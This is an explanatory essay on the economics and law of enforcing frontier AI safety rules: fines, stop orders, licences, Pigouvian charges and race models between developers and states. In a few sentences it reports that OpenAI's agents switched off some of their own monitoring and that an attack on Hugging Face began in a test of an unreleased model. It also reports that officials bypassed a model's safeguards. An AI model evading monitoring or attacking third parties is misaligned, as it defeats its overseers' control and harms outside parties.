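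### Companies worth less than the harm they could cause

A company that closes before paying is one example of what the economist Steven Shavell (1986) called *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone who is "judgment proof" cannot pay the full amount a court awards. A company can't lose more than it owns, so liability beyond that point doesn't affect its choices.

Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion. If it tests a new model fully, the chance of an accident that does $500 billion of harm is 2 percent. If it skips the tests, the chance is 3 percent. Testing costs it $2 billion in lost time. Skipping the tests adds $5 billion of expected harm, so they are well worth doing. But the developer can lose only $100 billion, so its own expected loss rises by only $1 billion. It therefore skips the tests, and would do so even if a court could award $5 trillion.

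This calculation assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Shavell showed that negligence rules, which make a company pay only if it failed to take proper care, can work better when companies can't pay in full. Under a negligence rule, this developer would escape liability by testing, which would save it 3 percent of $100 billion, or $3 billion, more than the $2 billion cost of the tests. The rule would persuade any company worth more than about $67 billion to test, while strict liability would persuade only those worth more than $200 billion. However, the court would have to find out whether the developer had done the tests, and a judgment-proof company that skipped them gains a lot by hiding it.

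A company's value also limits how well fines can deter violations that harm nobody. If the chance of a sanction is 10 percent, no fine can deter a violation that earns more than a tenth of what the company is worth. In Gan's baseline, a month's lead was worth 2.75 percent of a lab's value, so a fine could deter an established developer, but it might not deter a small challenger. Suppose a laboratory worth $10 billion could raise its chance of winning a $500 billion market by 5 percentage points by breaking a rule. It would gain $25 billion on average, so even the certain loss of the whole company would not deter it.

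### When everyone would suffer the same disaster

One might expect a developer to fear a global catastrophe even if no court could make it pay. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan argues that this fear may not slow a race at all. In his model, two players compete to deploy AGI, and the first to do so ends the race. If the winner takes everything, their expected payoffs are:

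- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the player that deploys first.
- −(1 − π)D for the other player.

V is the value of a safe system, π the probability that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it and D what each player loses in a catastrophe. The possible catastrophe lowers both payoffs by the same amount, (1 − π)D, so deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

For example, let π = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 100. If V is 20, the first to deploy expects 16 − 20 − 10 = −14, and the other player expects −20. Each would rather deploy than let its rival do so, although both would be better off if nobody did. Each prefers deploying first once V passes 12.5. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until V reached 62.5.

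A liability that falls only on the responsible player does affect how long the players wait. If the player that deploys a dangerous system must pay an extra amount, its expected payoff falls by (1 − π) times that amount while its rival's stays the same. Tan calculates that the liability must be 2D, or 200 in the example, to make the players wait as long as the planner would.

A player has to be liable for its own loss as well as its rival's. A company normally takes its own losses into account without any law, but here the player expects to suffer the same loss if its rival deploys, so that loss does not deter it from deploying.

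Tan concedes that nobody could post 2D if D is the cost of global ruin, and regards his results as a guide to direction. A smaller liability still helps, and one of 50 would raise the players' deployment threshold from 12.5 to 25. The full rule is more realistic for disasters that people survive, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

Nobody could collect after an existential catastrophe, so Tan proposes that developers put up the money before deployment, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit it, whether or not a disaster followed. Because the forfeit would be certain, it could be smaller than the penalty in Tan's formula, which a developer pays only if its system turns out to be dangerous. The example puts that chance at 20 percent, so a certain loss of 40 has the same effect as a 20 percent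 chance of losing 200. The general amount is 2(1 − π)D, which is still far beyond any company's means if D is the cost of global ruin.

Liability also doesn't change the size of the prize. Tan expects that a player facing total defeat might rationally give up even a very large deposit. He therefore suggests combining liability with a "windfall clause", an agreement to share the winnings. Even without liability, giving the loser 40 percent of the value in the example would make both players wait until V reached 62.5.

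Beliefs about safety can counteract liability. Without liability, a player that thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 percent will deploy once V reaches 6.25, half the earlier figure. Such a player hurries more when the possible disaster is larger, because it wants to keep its rival from deploying first.

The risk of catastrophe does not affect the players' choices only because each assumes that, if it waits, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins and a large enough risk can make mutual restraint stable. Fear of disaster may therefore still encourage restraint if developers can slow down together before anyone is close to deployment.

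### Who was enforcing the rules in late 2026

On September 1, 2026, a month after its enforcement powers under the AI Act began, the European Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to Mills. The requests covered safety, security and copyright. Written questions let a regulator inspect many companies at once with little effort, but the companies themselves supply the answers.

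New York has set up the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within its Department of Financial Services to administer the RAISE Act. The attorney general, who can seek the act's main penalties in court, announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, the National Law Review reports. A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. A state spokesperson declined to tell The Paypers how the state would pursue developers that fail to register. None of these bodies could enforce the act before it took effect in January 2027.

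California's law took effect in January 2026. By then, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). In February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). The dispute was about what OpenAI had promised, so detection was not the main difficulty.

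On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The suit relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a claim about conduct that harms a whole community. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Taking the profits would partly solve the problem of scale, because the amount taken grows with the company's gain.

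California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court had ruled on the allegations when the state filed the suit.

The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so the state could still use SB 53 in this case. But by mid-November, nine months after the Midas Project made its accusation, there was no public sign that the state had sought SB 53's own penalties from OpenAI. California took only four months to sue over the attack on Hugging Face, because the victim noticed the attack and made it public.

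## Orders to stop compared with fines that can be paid

California is suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and wants both penalties and a court order that would change how the company works. A company can pay a penalty and carry on as before, whereas an order forbids the conduct itself. In *Prices and Sanctions*, the legal scholar Robert Cooter (1984) drew a similar distinction between a price, which is money people must pay to do something the law permits, and a sanction, which is a loss the law imposes for doing something it forbids.

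### Prices and sanctions

A price such as a road toll can rise gradually with the distance driven, while a sanction such as a speeding ticket makes a driver's costs jump at the speed limit. According to a summary of Cooter's argument in Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, this jump helps keep most people on the legal side of a reasonable limit, so choosing the right limit may matter more than choosing the exact penalty. But some people treat the sanction as a price by comparing the expected penalty with what they would gain. A frontier developer is well placed to make this comparison because it has lawyers and revenue forecasts.

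When lawmakers can measure the harm from an activity but don't know how much of it is best, Cooter advises them to set a price and let people decide. He recommends a standard backed by a sanction when they know what people ought to do but can't measure the harm from doing otherwise. Safety testing seems closer to the second case, because a regulator may be confident that a developer should finish its tests before release without knowing how much harm skipping them would do to the public.

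*Irredeemable Acts, Rent Seeking, and the Limits of the Legal System* (De Geest, 2014) compares Cooter's distinction with a later one by Alex Raskolnikov, who sorts acts by whether they are inherently inefficient rather than by the best penalty for them. Under Raskolnikov's approach, a price might be appropriate for a late report, since the expense of filing on time could occasionally exceed the benefit. Releasing a model that is likely to help someone build a biological weapon would be prohibited, because no payment makes it worthwhile.

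### What a stop order does to the payoffs

A stop order is a legal order that halts training, release or sale. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 8, 6, 3 and 0, if a regulator halts all racers before they gain anything, the developers end up in mutual restraint whatever they intended. But a halted racer has wasted some work, which lowers its payoff by 1.

| | B restrains | B tries to race |
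|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 6, 5 |
| **A tries to race** | 5, 6 | 5, 5 |

Restraint is now dominant. The order removes the payoff of 8 for racing alone from the table, so its size doesn't matter. If racing alone were worth 80, a fine would have to exceed 74 to deter it, but the order would produce the same table, so a stop order doesn't have to grow with a developer's revenue.

The advantage depends on timing. Suppose the order comes in time with probability p and otherwise never comes. Against a restrained rival, a racer expects 5p + 8(1 − p), which is less than 6 only if p is above 67 percent. Against another racer, restraint is better only if p is above 75 percent. As the prize grows, the order has to be more reliable:

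| Payoff from racing alone | Fine above which restraint is dominant, if certain | Chance of a timely order above which restraint is dominant |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 75% |
| 20 | 14 | 93% |
| 80 | 74 | 99% |

A late order can still limit a developer's gain. In the earlier example, a developer gained $58 million by releasing a model a month early, or about $1.9 million a day. If a regulator withdrew the model after five days, the developer would keep less than $10 million, which a fine could cover much more easily. Fines and orders therefore work well together, because the order stops the gain and the fine removes what the developer has already earned.

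### Fuel economy and sulphur dioxide

Two American environmental programmes show when companies treat a penalty as a price. Since model year 1978, federal law has set average fuel-economy standards for each carmaker's fleet. A carmaker that missed the standard owed $5, later raised to $5.50, per vehicle in the fleet for every tenth of a mile per gallon it fell short. At the higher rate, a shortfall of 2 miles per gallon came to $110 per car, a small addition to the price of a luxury car.

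Many European carmakers treated the penalties as a cost of doing business and paid them year after year. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the standards, their penalties usually ranged from under $1 million to over $20 million a year. By the mid-2000s, carmakers had paid more than $500 million in total, none of it from American or Japanese companies, although they faced the same penalty rate. Economists have suggested that the American companies saw a violation as breaking the law and feared that their shareholders would sue.

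That reluctance did not last. General Motors paid $128.2 million for model years 2016 and 2017, and Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, paid $190.7 million for 2019 and 2020. NHTSA raised the rate to $14 from model year 2019, so a shortfall of 2 miles per gallon cost $280 per car. In July 2025 Congress set the penalty to zero, though the standards remained law, and NHTSA told carmakers that it would not fine them for model years from 2022 onward.

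The sulphur dioxide programme, which Congress created in 1990 to reduce acid rain, had a much better record. Power plants needed a permit for every ton they emitted, and could buy and sell permits. At the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) annual auctions, a permit cost about $66 in 1996 and about $200 in 1999. A plant that emitted a ton without a permit owed $2,000, adjusted for inflation from 1990, and had to give up a permit from the following year. The EPA reported full compliance in each of the first five years of trading, 1995 to 1999.

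The programme used both of Cooter's instruments. The permit was a price, so a plant that found it expensive to cut emissions could pay another plant to do it instead. The penalty was a sanction, and from 1995 to 1999 it was at least ten times the price of a permit, so no plant had a reason to emit without one. When the price of a permit rose above $1,500 at the end of 2005, the penalty was still about twice as much.

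The cases differed in other ways besides the size of the penalty. Plants could obey cheaply by buying permits or switching to low-sulphur coal, which had become less expensive to transport by rail, while carmakers would have had to redesign their cars or sell different ones. Most coal-fired units also had chimney monitors that measured emissions continuously and recorded them hourly. If a monitor failed, the rules generally required high estimates for the missing data, so a plant gained little from a broken one. Violators owed the penalty without a trial.

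Fuel economy is easy to measure too, so good measurement alone does not explain the difference. Carmakers paid the fines because paying was cheaper than complying. An AI regulator would have both problems. The fine may be less than the gain from breaking the rule, and no instrument measures the danger of a training run the way a chimney monitor measures sulphur. OpenAI's agents were also able to switch off some of their monitoring.

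### Who could halt a model

A regulator that can't set the right fine for a dangerous model might prefer to prohibit the model. Several laws and proposals would allow this, but they differ in who has to be convinced and how soon.

| Power | Who acts | On what proof | How fast | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | European Commission | No fixed threshold of harm | No deadline for acting | Models on the EU market |
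| Frontier Act, proposed | US Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | On delivery of the order | Development, release and internal use |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk above a threshold of harm | After a court hearing | Release or use |
| AI Kill Switch Act, proposed | Department of Homeland Security | A reported incident | Developers have 15 days to report | Systems offered to third parties |

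Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. It can first discuss the matter with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to dangerous models.

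The Commission's power applies to making a model available on the market, so it largely doesn't cover models that a developer trains and uses only internally. The penalty for ignoring a request is also the ordinary fine of at most 3 percent of turnover. A developer that has $70 billion in turnover, earns a fifth of it in Europe and keeps half of that after costs would earn back the maximum fine of $2.1 billion in about 110 days. Unless the Commission fined it again or found another way to enforce the restriction, the developer could ignore even this order, pay the fine and keep the model on the market.

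The House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), would go further by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed a present or impending catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of several causes, such as help with a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapon, or a model that evades its developer's control.

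The procedure has several steps:

1. An independent verification organisation that finds an imminent risk tells the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without such a report.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the order comes first. It takes effect on delivery and lasts at most 45 days.
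3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The government must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court decides otherwise.

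A company that defied such an order would owe up to $10 million a day, which is about 5 percent of daily revenue for a developer with a $70 billion run rate. If the halted model brought in more than about a tenth of that developer's revenue at a 50 percent profit margin, paying the fine would cost less than obeying. To address this, the bill requires a court to order compliance once the government has shown a violation, and anyone who willfully breaks the order faces up to ten years in prison. The bill also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by renaming the same system.

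The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The maximum fine for defying an emergency order would be $20 million a day, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. But the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. It might not have applied to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model and came to light two days before the bill was introduced. In late November the bill was still in committee.

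### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company had called in June for a legal power to block or delay dangerous releases, according to Quartz (2026). The draft would let the government use that power only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic's June proposal had also listed AI systems that speed up AI development as a category of catastrophic risk.

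Anthropic's draft bill has almost the same numbers as the Frontier Act, but a federal judge in Washington would make the decision. Commerce officials convinced that a model was dangerous would have to ask the judge to suspend it, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains. No other federal agency could halt a model's development, release or internal use by itself. Press accounts describe the judge's power as covering a model's release or use. If that power did not extend to training, no federal official could stop a dangerous training run on these grounds under the draft.

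Getting a court order takes time, and at a gain of $1.9 million a day, the developer makes about $14 million for each week of argument. If the danger really is imminent, the harm that could happen during the delay matters more than that money. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but they would only have to register with the Commerce Department, not get a licence. The developer could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

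Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, but weaker than the Frontier Act. Within days of the leak, Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws, which it described as not precise enough. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill in November as an early, private draft.

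### Licences before training or release

A developer subject to stop orders may continue until the government acts, while one that needs a licence must wait for approval. A regulator that is slow, short of staff or unsure what to do therefore permits a dangerous model under stop orders and blocks a safe one under licensing. Licences also make some violations easier to find. Anyone can see that a company has released a model without approval, though an unlicensed training run is harder to notice.

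The United States has considered this approach. A Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024), would have created an office to review models for national security risks and prohibited the release of risky ones, but it never passed. In June 2026, an executive order asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). By October, the administration had a framework that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

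The main drawback of a licence is that safe models have to wait too. Suppose developers release 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous, and a review takes a month. If each month of waiting costs a developer $58 million, the delays to the 19 safe models cost about $1.1 billion a year. A licence is better than a stop order only if it prevents more than $1.1 billion a year in harm that the order would have missed. A single catastrophe at the threshold in the two American bills would cause nearly that much. The true cost of waiting is probably lower, because part of what a developer gains by releasing early comes from its rivals, who keep it when everyone waits.

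The licensing office also needs tests it can rely on. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a related criticism of OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, saying that they were presented as a list of obligations but were actually a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites. If a licence depended on an evaluation nobody knows how to do, the office would have to either block all new models or approve them as a formality.

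### The case against orders to stop

The US government issued something close to a stop order in June 2026. Days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, officials found a way to bypass the model's safeguards. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The models stayed off for nearly three weeks.

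The order was much faster than any fine, but that speed makes mistakes more likely. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the response "disproportionate" and said the same approach could halt every new release in the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, accepted that the government should be able to restrict dangerous technology. But he argued that the concern in this case was vague and rested on a misunderstanding, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026).

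A regulator that fines a company by mistake can return the money with interest, but one that halts a model by mistake can't return three weeks of lost work or the customers who left. Suppose the halted model earns $9.6 million a day after costs, or 5 percent of revenue at a $70 billion annual run rate. A three-week halt would cost the developer about $200 million, not counting lost customers. The order is worth that cost if the model would otherwise have had more than a 20 percent chance of doing $1 billion of harm, or more than a 0.2 percent chance of doing $100 billion. Waiting for strong proof therefore makes sense when the possible harm is near the threshold in the American bills, but very little sense when it is far above it.

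Officials can also misuse the power. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the legal basis for the June order as an unprecedented use of export-control law. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order.

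Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had rejected the company's limits on the use of its models for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California found the government's measures probably unlawful and temporarily blocked them, Faegre Drinker reports, but a panel of appeals judges in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions, according to MeriTalk. Because of this dispute, a developer might doubt that the government would use a stop order only for safety, although the dispute was not about a dangerous model and these accounts contain no evidence that the June order was retaliation.

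Such doubts weaken the order as a deterrent, because a developer that might be halted even if it is careful has less reason to be careful. Suppose an order lowers a developer's payoff by 8. If the government halts half of all racers and no careful developers, racing carries an expected loss of 4. If it also halts a quarter of careful developers, restraint carries an expected loss of 2, and the gap between the two losses falls from 4 to 2. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 8, that gap is no longer large enough to make any developer choose restraint.

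The Frontier Act tries to limit this danger with written findings, expiry dates and reports to Congress. The bill would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, though an official might still cite a different reason. The Institute for Law & AI sees the June episode as an argument for some kind of statute, whether or not the decision itself was wise.

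A power to shut down a company's main product can also be too drastic to use. If the only choice is between a full halt and nothing, officials may wait until the danger is obvious, and developers will expect them to. The Frontier Act would let the Secretary restrict only particular users, purposes or ways of access, or allow a model to run with specified safeguards. If a partial restriction cost a tenth as much as a full halt, it would be worthwhile when the model had a 2 percent chance of doing $1 billion of harm, rather than a 20 percent chance.

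### A charge instead of an order

A Pigouvian charge, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a price equal to the harm an activity does to others. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that races against a restrained rival lowers the rival's payoff from 6 to 0, so it would pay 6. If the rival is also racing, the developer lowers the rival's payoff from 8 to 3 and would pay 5. After the charge, racing yields 2 against a restrained rival and −2 against a racer, while restraint yields 6 and 0. Restraint is therefore the dominant strategy, even though racing is not prohibited.

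A charge and a stop order have different effects when racing is worth more. If T were 13, a lone racer would have 7 left after the charge and would race. The two developers' payoffs would then total 13 before the charge, compared with 12 under mutual restraint. The charge allows racing when the gain exceeds the harm, while a stop order would prevent it. But if the charge left out harm to the public, it would allow races that harmed society far more than they benefited the developers.

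*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, June 2026) proposes a milder charge that needs no government to impose it. A "matchmaker" would help labs find partners to share computing power, data or research with. Cooperation speeds up the labs, which leaves less time for safety work. For each deal, the matchmaker would charge a fee equal to the extra harm it expected from the speedup, and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended.

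For example, suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 and each year of earlier deployment makes an unsafe system 7 percentage points more likely. A deal that brings deployment forward by a fifth of a year adds an expected loss of 1.4, so the fee is 1.4. If the deal is worth 2 to the labs, they pay the fee and go ahead. If a catastrophe would cost 200 instead, the fee is 2.8 and they give up the deal.

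Kapelko builds on Tan's model, in which developers may deploy AGI even though doing so has negative expected value. He shows that the fees could eventually pay for enough safety research to end that situation. But this result holds only if the research doesn't also make AI much more capable. If too much of the money speeds up the race, arranging more deals doesn't help.

The scheme charges labs for cooperating, so a lab that races alone pays nothing. Labs could also make the same deal directly. Kapelko assumes this would usually cost them more than the fee, because they would have to find suitable partners, negotiate and check each other's conduct without help. Kapelko also assumes the matchmaker would exclude labs caught making their own deals. In the example with a fee of 1.4, two labs that could arrange their own deal for 1 would have a reason to do so. If they did, the race would speed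 up without any payment for safety research.

A larger possible catastrophe makes this problem worse, because it raises the fee but not the cost of a private deal. The matchmaker also has to quantify the catastrophe before it can charge anything, whereas an official issuing a stop order only has to decide that the danger exceeds the legal threshold.

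## Rivals outside the law and governments that hesitate to enforce

Fines, stop orders and charges work only on developers that the law can reach. If one developer in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 8, 6, 3 and 0 faces an expected penalty of 3.5 for racing and its rival faces none, the rival races because racing is still its dominant choice. The covered developer then gets 0 if it restrains itself and 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 if it races, so it restrains itself.

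| Who the law covers | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 |
| Only the first | 0 | 8 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

Obeying is the first developer's best choice, but the law lowers its payoff by 3 and raises its rival's by 5. The public gets some protection because one developer races instead of two. In Gan's model, restraint by one lab out of three achieves 27 percent of what a common rule would.

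The covered developer gains 3 if lawmakers repeal the law and 6 if they extend it to the rival. If both campaigns cost the same, it should lobby for extension unless repeal is more than twice as likely to succeed. The rival loses 2 from an extension and 5 from a repeal, so it prefers the current law. But if the rival is foreign, domestic lawmakers may be unable to extend the law to it, which would leave repeal as the covered developer's only way to gain.

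Partial coverage also raises the penalty needed to sustain restraint. When the law covers both developers, an expected penalty just above 2 can be enough if they trust each other. That penalty is too low if one developer is outside the law and certain to race. Even at a penalty of 2.5, the covered developer gets 0.5 by racing and paying the penalty, and 0 by obeying, so it races too.

The result changes if the outsider's temptation is 5 instead of 8. A penalty above 3 makes restraint dominant for the covered developer, and the outsider knows this. The outsider then gets 6 by restraining and 5 by racing, so it restrains even though no law requires it to. In an assurance game, a law that binds one developer can therefore restrain both.

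### Who falls outside, and how soon an outsider could lead

Some developers are too small for the law to cover. California's SB 53 has a $500 million revenue threshold and covers only models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A fixed computing threshold also weakens as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell by two thirds each year, matching a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today would take only 10^26 a year from now, and the law would not cover the developer of the new model.

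Laws are harder to enforce against foreign developers. A state or the EU can apply its law to a foreign company that sells there, but it may struggle to collect a fine from one with no staff or money in its territory. If the company publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can run a copy, and governments cannot recall every copy.

How much this matters depends on how far behind the outsiders are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In late 2025 it put the average lag of open-weight models at about three months. Both estimates predate the leading models of autumn 2026, so the gaps may have changed.

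If the outsider keeps its old speed, the time it needs to catch up is its lag divided by the share of speed that the law takes from the leaders:

| Speed of the covered developers | Outsider 3 months behind | 7 months behind | 14 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halted | 3 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| Half speed | 6 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 90 percent of full speed | 30 months | 70 months | 140 months |

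A one-month delay for safety tests would cut a seven-month lead to six and change little else, but a long halt in one country would eliminate the lead within months. The table may exaggerate the danger, because trailing developers learn from the leaders' models and papers and might slow down when the leaders do.

Export controls can also slow rivals that the law doesn't reach. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The United States has licensed some sales, including Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If chip controls slowed Chinese developers by a fifth, a law could slow American developers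 by a fifth without reducing their lead.

### RAND's model of a race between states

Foreign rivals also affect whether a government enforces its own law. Suppose a developer that races is certain to be caught and the fine is 6. If developers think the government will impose the fine only 40 percent of the time, for fear of helping a foreign competitor, the expected penalty is 2.4 and they race. A government that enforces limits on its own developers is exercising restraint, so two governments can face the same game as two companies.

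Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model this game for the research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose a baseline path or an accelerated one, which takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI first. The model depends on three quantities:

- G is how much more the first country gets than the second.
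- x is the chance that a country on the baseline path beats one that accelerates. It is below one half.
- c is the cost that each country bears if either of them accelerates.

Countries on the same path have equal chances of winning. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)G, but bears the cost c. If (0.5 − x)G is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, the game is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

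For example, if the first country gets 20, the second gets 4, and x is 25 percent, acceleration improves a country's prospects by 0.25 × (20 − 4) = 4.

| Cost of acceleration, c | T | R | P | S | Confidence needed to restrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 12 | 9 | 5 | No confidence is enough |
| 6 | 10 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| 12 | 4 | 12 | 0 | −4 | 33% |

A greater danger lowers the confidence a country needs, but never to zero. In every row, a country whose rival accelerates gains 4 (P − S) by accelerating too, because the rival has already exposed both countries to the full danger. So neither country would restrain alone, however bad the catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country added to the danger.

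In the repeated version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. They can agree to stay on the baseline path and to accelerate forever if either one breaks the agreement. Ignoring what they earn along the way, the agreement holds if c is greater than (0.5 − x)G multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. With c = 3, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma, but the repeated agreement holds if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, because one round's head start is then worth only 0.4. If the chance rises to 80 percent, the head start is worth 3.2 and the agreement fails. Countries that wait until AGI is close may therefore be unable to sustain an agreement.

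Earnings in each round can also break the agreement. At a 10 percent chance per round, it fails if each country earns about 0.3 more per round under joint acceleration than under joint restraint, even if a country that accelerates alone earns no more than that. Ordinary profits from better AI products could have this effect.

Abraham and colleagues stress that the threat works only if each country can detect the other speeding up. They also assume that governments direct their companies. This leaves out domestic enforcement, since a government can't choose the baseline path unless its developers follow it.

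### When a state might pause alone

The moratorium model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows a state to restrain itself even if its rival races. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Each of two states chooses to pause or race. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a catastrophe, which has a 15 percent chance of happening if the winner raced and no chance if it paused. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but by less when technological uncertainty, σ, is high.

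For two equally capable states, with b = 0.15/σ, the formulas give two thresholds:

- A state pauses if its rival pauses when C > W(1 − e^(−b))/0.3 − 1.
- A state pauses even if its rival races when C > 0.85W(e^b − 1)/0.3 − 1.

| Assumptions | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
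| Loser keeps 30 percent, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the first threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds, they are in an assurance game, and above the second, each pauses whatever the other does. In the first row, both states would pause without a treaty if a catastrophe were nine times as bad as a safe victory is good.

When two states are unequal, the leader can choose to pause while the other races. Suppose the winner takes all, σ is 0.1, and the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. By racing while the leader pauses, the other state raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. If C is 2, the other state races, and the leader still prefers to pause because pausing is worth 0.51 to it and racing is worth 0.45. The leader is like a country that enforces safety rules at home although foreign developers ignore them.

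The two models give different results when only one side restrains itself because they rest on different assumptions about where the danger comes from. In RAND's model, one accelerating country exposes everyone to the full harm, so a careful rival makes nobody safer. In the moratorium model, only the winner's precautions matter, so there is no danger if a careful leader wins. Gan's model falls between the two, since a lab that restrains itself removes only the danger it would have caused.

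The word "moratorium" is also misleading here, because the formulas describe slow, careful development better than a halt. In them, a state that pauses can still win, and when both pause, one still ends up with safe superintelligence. A state that stopped while its rival continued would have no chance of winning, and so would lose the chance of a safe win that makes a unilateral pause attractive.

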